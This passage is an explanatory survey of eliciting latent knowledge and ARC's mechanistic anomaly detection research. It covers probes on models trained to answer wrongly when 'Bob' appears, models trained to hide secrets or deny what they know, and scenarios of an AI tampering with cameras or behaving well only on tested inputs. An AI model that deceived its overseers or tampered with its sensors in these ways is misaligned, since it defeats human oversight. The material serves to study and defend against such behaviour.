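There is also an argument that no automatic method could safely identify human concepts from a limited set of easy cases. Suppose a method is guaranteed never to report that the diamond is in the vault when it isn't, and to correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We could then add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor and reporter, and repeat. If we can always find a suitable predictor, the process can't stop until it has covered every case, however strange.

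But extending a concept to strange cases can depend on what people value. If a plan rearranged a diamond's atoms into their mirror image, the owner probably wouldn't mind. A pet dog changed in the same way would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer use ordinary food. A method that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would need to know that this change matters. According to the argument, no method could learn enough from the training data to offer both guarantees, because the data contained only answers to factual questions.

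There are several objections:

- The process may go on forever without covering every case. A program that classifies essays by topic might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would handle new cases in every round, but never a difficult essay.
- A perfect guarantee is unrealistic. With an independent 1% chance of error in each round, the chance of at least one error in 100 rounds is 63%.
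- Repetition can't create information. Anything the last round establishes must already follow from the original data and the method's assumptions. Defenders of the argument agree, and see this as a reason to doubt that the two guarantees are possible together.
- A reporter could answer "unclear" in strange cases, and the system could choose plans for which the answer is clear.

The last objection seems the strongest for the diamond in the vault. Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to questions with clear answers. A model might represent a chair as constantly changing fields, but its answer should still be that this is the chair you sat on a minute ago, unless someone has swapped it for a copy. The researchers think such answers may be enough to keep people safe while people work out the harder questions themselves. But recognizing which cases are unclear may require knowledge of human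 values, as with the dog.

Arbital makes a more limited claim about values. Someone making diamonds who discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon, counts. How much we should care about chimpanzees is a similar but harder question, because they have some of the abilities we value in people but not others. Finding the right feature in a model wouldn't settle either question. Whether a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture depends much less on values.

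### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested parts of this problem on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the models had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 models, eight for each of 12 tasks.

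They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true answers from false ones using only Alice's prompts. In those prompts the true answer was also the answer the model had learned to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. Testing the probes on Bob's prompts showed which they had learned to detect.

The researchers scored each probe by its chance of ranking a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one that used the model's knowledge fully scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

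| Type of probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, comparing activations for the two possible answers | 75% |
| Difference between average activations for true and false cases | 69% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search, fitted to easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, fitted to all questions | 15% |

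Contrast-consistent search needs almost no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1. Including hard questions that people can't label made it much worse, though one might expect them to help. The share of the gap that the best probe recovered varied by task, from 49% for subtraction to 92% for whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. This range excludes three tasks in which the models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob.

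Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe worked nearly as well as the best one. This fits ARC's idea of penalizing reporters that rely on late stages of the calculation. The researchers also trained a detector to recognize activations that differed unusually from those for Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95.

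These results are encouraging for the second premise, but the experiment does little to test the first. The models had learned from human text and answered questions in human terms, so they very probably had the relevant concepts already. The experiment also doesn't include a feature for what a person would mistakenly believe, except where Bob's errors resemble human ones.

### Probes on harder questions and other kinds of lie

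Later studies found that success on easy cases often doesn't carry over to harder ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts. The probes worked on other questions that required only recalling facts, but did much worse on most questions that required counting. Probes trained on one-operation arithmetic also got worse as the number of operations grew. On the counting task, a newly trained probe could still read the truth from the activations, so the activations contained the information but the original probe had not learned to read it.

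*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement used to train it, and probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another. But neither those five probes nor the probes from earlier work detected sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on lies in which the usual expectation of honesty was reversed scored only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which is worse than guessing. Training on all the types together worked well. This model therefore has a general truth direction, but training a probe on a narrow set of labels may not find it.

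A probe can also learn the wrong thing without failing ordinary tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the truth always matches the answer a model is supposed to give, researchers can't tell which of the two a probe has learned. Testing the probe on more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because the two still match. Researchers need cases where the truth and the expected answer differ, but in the vault these are the cases that people can't label.

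Using fewer labels also risks finding the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy cases. All became less accurate when the data contained another prominent feature, such as sycophancy. Most followed the more prominent feature even when the prompt specified a different one. So a concept can be privileged, in the sense of being easy to find, without being the one we want.

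### Models that withhold what they know

Other researchers have tried to recover facts that a model uses but won't state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it, one follows coded instructions without revealing them, and one gives advice suited to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The last model had to infer the gender from 500 training examples that never stated it. An auditor, which was a smaller model, then tried to guess each secret using different methods.

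The most successful methods didn't look inside the model. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of a confession and let the model finish it. Methods that read the activations also helped the auditor, but less. These included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict.

Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that give false or misleading answers on censored topics. These models provide a more natural test because nobody trained them for the experiment. Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers: removing the usual chat format, including examples in the prompt, and further training on general honesty data. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. When asked to judge its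 own answers, a censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated data offered another way to detect falsehoods, with less computation.

In these experiments, the model could already express the secret in words, which makes the task easier than learning about the diamond from a model that may not represent diamonds. If we prompted such a model with "The diamond is actually", its completion could still be what a person would believe.

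*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method for cases that people can't check. During training, the model receives feedback from evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. Users then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extrapolates to an evaluator who knows the truth. If it extrapolates to a very careful person instead, a good enough picture in front of the camera will still fool that person.

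## Gliders in the Game of Life: picking out a concept as the reason for a pattern

ARC's main proposal for the diamond problem is to find the usual reason why a predictor's output shows the diamond and then check whether that reason still applies in a new case, rather than to train a network to answer questions. In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Christiano (2022) works through the idea in an artificial world whose physics is simple enough to follow.

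The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every timestep, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

### A pattern that needs a reason

Suppose some scientists don't know these rules and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. B fires exactly 100 steps after A on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often as if the two were independent (0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%). The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know what it is made of.

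The scientists train a network to generate realistic readings, and it reproduces the pattern. Suppose it does so by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, simulating 1,000 steps and outputting what happens at A and B. The network's computation then contains the gliders, and the scientists want to pick them out without having to recognize them.

They need a heuristic argument for this. Such an argument treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, which nobody has proved, because they know of no reason to expect any other figure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that such a conclusion can always be revised if someone finds further structure.

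The simplest heuristic argument about the grid treats all cells as independent at every step:

1. At the start, each cell has a 10% chance of being alive.
2. A live cell then has an 18.2% chance of having two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell has a 3.3% chance of having exactly three. The chance of being alive after one step is therefore 0.1 × 18.2% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or about 5%.
3. Repeating the calculation with this new figure gives about 0.7% after two steps, and the estimate then falls rapidly towards zero.

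The figure for one step is exact, but the later figures are too low, because after that step live cells tend to be next to each other and some clumps survive indefinitely. The argument also treats A and B as independent, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

A better argument describes a way for the pattern to arise:

1. At each cell, there is a chance of about 0.004% that the starting grid happens to contain the five live cells of a glider.
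2. By the simple argument, the cells in the glider's path will probably be empty.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules take it through A and then, 25 squares and 100 steps later, through B.

The pattern should therefore occur on about 0.004% of timesteps. This is still less than half the true figure, partly because gliders can also form later, but it is 40 times the figure for independent sensors.

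### Judging a new case

The glider argument relies on a glider appearing in the simulation and nothing getting in its way. When the network generates a new A-B pattern, a program can check whether both happened. If either didn't, the pattern had another cause.

ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection and wants to use it to detect normal outputs produced by an abnormal mechanism. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the vault. The diamond usually looks the same between frames because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but this explanation no longer applies. ARC hopes the method could also catch an AI that behaves well in training for one reason and appears to behave well later for another.

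A realistic argument would include several reasons for the pattern. In Christiano's illustration, A and B also fire by coincidence on 0.0001% of timesteps, and an "acorn", a small pattern that grows into a large one, sets off both on 0.000001%. An argument that listed all these reasons would cover almost any new case, including the ones the scientists want to exclude.

Christiano therefore makes the test stricter. A new case counts as a glider only if every argument that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data also covers the new case. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the other 0.01%. Every argument that reaches the 99.9% threshold must include gliders, but some can leave out acorns, so a pattern caused by an acorn fails the test.

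This version relaxes the necessity test in two ways. An argument may leave a small part of its target unexplained, and the competing arguments are all about one particular network. A concept could be unavoidable under this test even if another network produced the same readings without it.

If 1,000 equally common mechanisms kept the diamond in view, each would account for 0.1% of the effect. If the first concession were that large, an argument could leave out any one mechanism, so every new case would fail. The allowance has to be smaller than the share of each acceptable mechanism but larger than the share of tampering in the training data, and there may be no such number.

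Splitting an argument into special cases causes a more serious problem. Someone could pick four cells, far from the sensors, that are all alive at the start of the new run but in only 0.01% of runs overall. They could then split the glider argument into two parts, one for runs in which all four cells start alive and one for the rest. The second part still explains about 99.99% of the correlation but doesn't cover the new run. A similar split is possible for any run, so nothing would ever count as a glider.

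The four cells have nothing to do with gliders, and ARC hopes to use this fact to rule out the trick. If an argument includes an assumption but never uses it, perhaps the argument should count as covering cases where the assumption is false. Another option is to find one good argument and allow only deletions from it, so that nobody can add irrelevant distinctions. Either rule needs a precise account of when an argument uses an assumption, much like the accounts of explanatory proof that try to exclude irrelevant steps.

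### The step that has to pass through the glider

A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. Suppose a gun forms by chance, which never happened in the training data, and one of its gliders sets off A and then B. The scientists would want to count this as a glider. But in the argument they found, gliders appear at random in the starting grid. This one came from a gun, so the method would reject it.

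The same thing could happen in the vault. If the training data included no attempts to steal the diamond, a new defence against a thief would be as unusual as tampering with the camera. A method that rejected both might keep people safe, but it would prevent the AI from protecting the diamond in new ways.

Christiano's proposed solution is to look for the latest common cause of the two readings. A glider from a gun and an ordinary glider have different origins, but from A onwards their histories are the same. The revised method considers only arguments that explain three things:

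- the correlation between A and B in the training data;
- the fact that A fires in the new case;
- the fact that B fires in the new case.

The new case fails if any such argument leaves the connection between its two readings unexplained.

If two separate gliders hit A and B at the right times, an argument can explain each reading without connecting them, so the case fails. Christiano hopes that this is impossible when one glider from a gun causes both readings. Any argument for the usual correlation should have to include the claim that if a glider passes through A and meets no debris, B fires 100 steps later. Any argument for B's new reading should have to show that a glider passed through A and met no debris. Together these claims explain the connection, whether or not anyone intended them to.

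The proposal therefore depends on a concept being unavoidable in arguments, and nobody has proved that the glider is. For example, one can explain B's reading by describing the cells around B one step earlier, without mentioning A. To rule out such explanations, the method has to require that arguments start from the network's input. It also has to define what it means to explain a correlation in a single case, since correlations normally concern many cases. Christiano thought such a definition was possible for one simple kind of heuristic argument but was unsure whether the proposal would work.

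The theorem about natural latents doesn't apply here because it covers only quantities that one can recover from any part of the data. After A fires, B fires 100 steps later only a tenth of the time, so someone who sees only A's reading can't tell whether a glider is on its way to B.

### The replica strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, posed the problem of how to get a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. Christiano applies the same reasoning to this problem. People can identify strawberries by properties that occur together, such as the colour, the seeds and the taste. Under Christiano's proposal, something is a strawberry if it has those properties together for the usual reason.

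| Object | Strawberry? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Picked in a field by a robot | Yes | Like other strawberries, it kept its properties while something moved it |
| Imitation made in a laboratory | No | Someone designed it to look and taste right |
| Grown from an artificial copy of a strawberry's genome | No | Its genes occur together because someone copied them |
| Exact copy, atom by atom | No | Its properties occur together because of the copying machine |
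| Smashed on the way and perfectly rebuilt | Probably not | It has its properties because of the repair |

The first verdict assumes that the method can recognize the common cause even if robots have never picked strawberries. The second assumes that the training data contained very few imitations good enough to pass the scientists' checks.

Christiano initially thought that rejecting the exact copy was a mistake but came to think it was right. Someone who asks an AI to take them across town doesn't want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination. The comparison is less convincing for fruit, since many shoppers would accept the copied strawberry. Ordinary strawberries have both the right atoms and the right history, so we can't tell from them whether people care about the atoms or the history. The method settles the question in favour of history, and its users would need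 to know that they agreed with that choice.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC also needs a way to tell when an argument has explained enough. Its method, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things had to "work out" for it to be true, to the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each process all eight, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations.

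| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so each "true" output carries 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. The last line of the table explains everything, because the two patterns together make the bottom half the negation of the top half, so one half must always be true.

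Surprise accounting is a version of the length test that measures an explanation's length and accuracy on the same scale. By this measure, the parts of a concept may have almost no benefit by themselves. The pattern of NOT gates reduces the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit until someone also notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs. A search that kept only observations with an immediate benefit could easily miss the concept of negation.

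As with the length test, the result depends on what we assume. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit only because the example assumes that every such gate is either an AND or an OR. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits.

### Must there be a reason?

None of this helps if some behaviour has no explanation. ARC relies on a version of Gowers's no-coincidence principle that computer scientists could try to prove or refute. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers reversible circuits, which take 3n bits, return 3n bits, and always give different outputs for different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

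If n is 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, about a million. For a random circuit, each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 successes. The chance of no successes is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has no successes, because it turns every input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones.

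ARC conjectures that there is always a reason of this kind. More precisely, it conjectures that there is a fast program that checks a proposed explanation of a circuit. The program would accept some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the coincidence, but no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

The 99% figure avoids the conflict DeDeo found between good reasons and short proofs. If it were 100%, the explanations would amount to short proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most specialists reject. At 99%, the checker may sometimes accept a bad explanation, so an explanation can be a good reason without being a proof. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible additional assumption, even a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

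The principle doesn't cover every unlikely event. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that a coincidence should count as less outrageous the longer it takes to describe. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit descriptions. If each describes something with a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and these need no explanation.

### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by whether they can predict a network's average behaviour better than running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a disaster happens only if three conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one disaster. But if we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each chance from about a million runs and multiply the results, which gives 10⁻¹⁸ from three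 million runs in total.

ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, these estimates must not rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose we use a heuristic argument to estimate that a network's average output over 1,024 inputs is 0. We then test 100 of those inputs, and the output is 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, and would change to 1 only if we had a reason why the output is always 1. This seems unreasonable for a simple network, but it makes sense if a model may be behaving well only on the inputs that people test.

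The matching sampling principle says that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that takes no longer than sampling and is at least as accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions. For each particular network, the estimator may use an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the network's size. If the estimator had to answer only one question, the "explanation" could simply state the answer.

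The principle has some support from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track how neurons' average values and the relationships among small groups of neurons change from layer to layer. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best methods did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the chances of some events too rare to appear in a sample that used similar compute.

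These results address the noise that made strict proofs about networks so loose. ARC's heuristic estimates for the network that finds the largest of several numbers were also much closer to its true accuracy than the guaranteed bounds were. But random networks haven't learned any concepts, so success with them doesn't show that the method can find a concept such as the glider, and trained networks remain an open problem.

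### Explanations that nobody can read

The scientists in the example could read the glider argument and discover that a glider is a pattern of five cells. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read explanations of large models in this way. Its explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and only a program would use them.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, applies this to a network that plays chess. With a good explanation, an estimator could predict how often the network would beat a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. If the network had stopped trying to win, the estimate would fall. But the output would never contain the word "trying", and nobody could learn the rules of chess from the explanation.

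A concept could therefore be essential to every good explanation of a model and still be alien to people. ARC's method would let people use such a concept without understanding it, by asking whether the diamond appears for the usual reason. They would not have to translate the model's concepts into human ones, but they would still have to choose the training cases and the readings that pick out the right cause.

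### Obstacles

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025, left with serious doubts about the plan. One doubt concerns facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did, and an explanation has to accept this as a brute fact. But it mustn't also accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a brute fact, because that could conceal deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to distinguish the two kinds of fact.

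Christiano has since replied that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, such as a chess program. ARC would accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world, and would prefer those facts to be simple. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes the goal clearer but more ambitious.

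Matolcsi also points out that people often explain events by someone's goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and want it there. We might explain the vault by saying that a competent AI wants the camera to show the diamond. That explanation would fit honest protection and tampering equally well, so we couldn't use the method to tell them apart.

False alarms are another worry, because even a thief's new type of drill might make a successful defence look abnormal. To tell tampering from defence, ARC has considered relying on the tendency of half-finished tampering to produce inconsistent pictures, with the diamond visible on one camera and missing on another. A half-finished defence would usually let the thief take the diamond, and all the cameras would show it missing. But if the thief is also tampering with the cameras and the AI is defending them, a half-finished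 defence would produce inconsistent pictures too.

A different objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can distinguish it from a scrambled version of another program with the same size and behaviour. One of the two original programs might use the concept of a glider as an intermediate step, and the other might not. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of the finished network could tell which of the two it came from.

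*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's view, says ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. The objection shows that analysis would fail on some networks, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. ARC's approach is still a plan, though, and the same account says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

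### The position in 2026

Mechanistic anomaly detection has made less progress than estimation. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned the idea of detecting the wrong mechanism into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to understand why models perform well at all. An outside researcher's *MAD Agenda* proposes some such conjectures.

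*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested ways to detect when models like those trained to give wrong answers for Bob had switched mechanisms. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. They didn't use the kind of explanation that ARC hopes to find, so the results are weak evidence about whether the gliders proposal would succeed.

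Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is practical. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks by its own standard.
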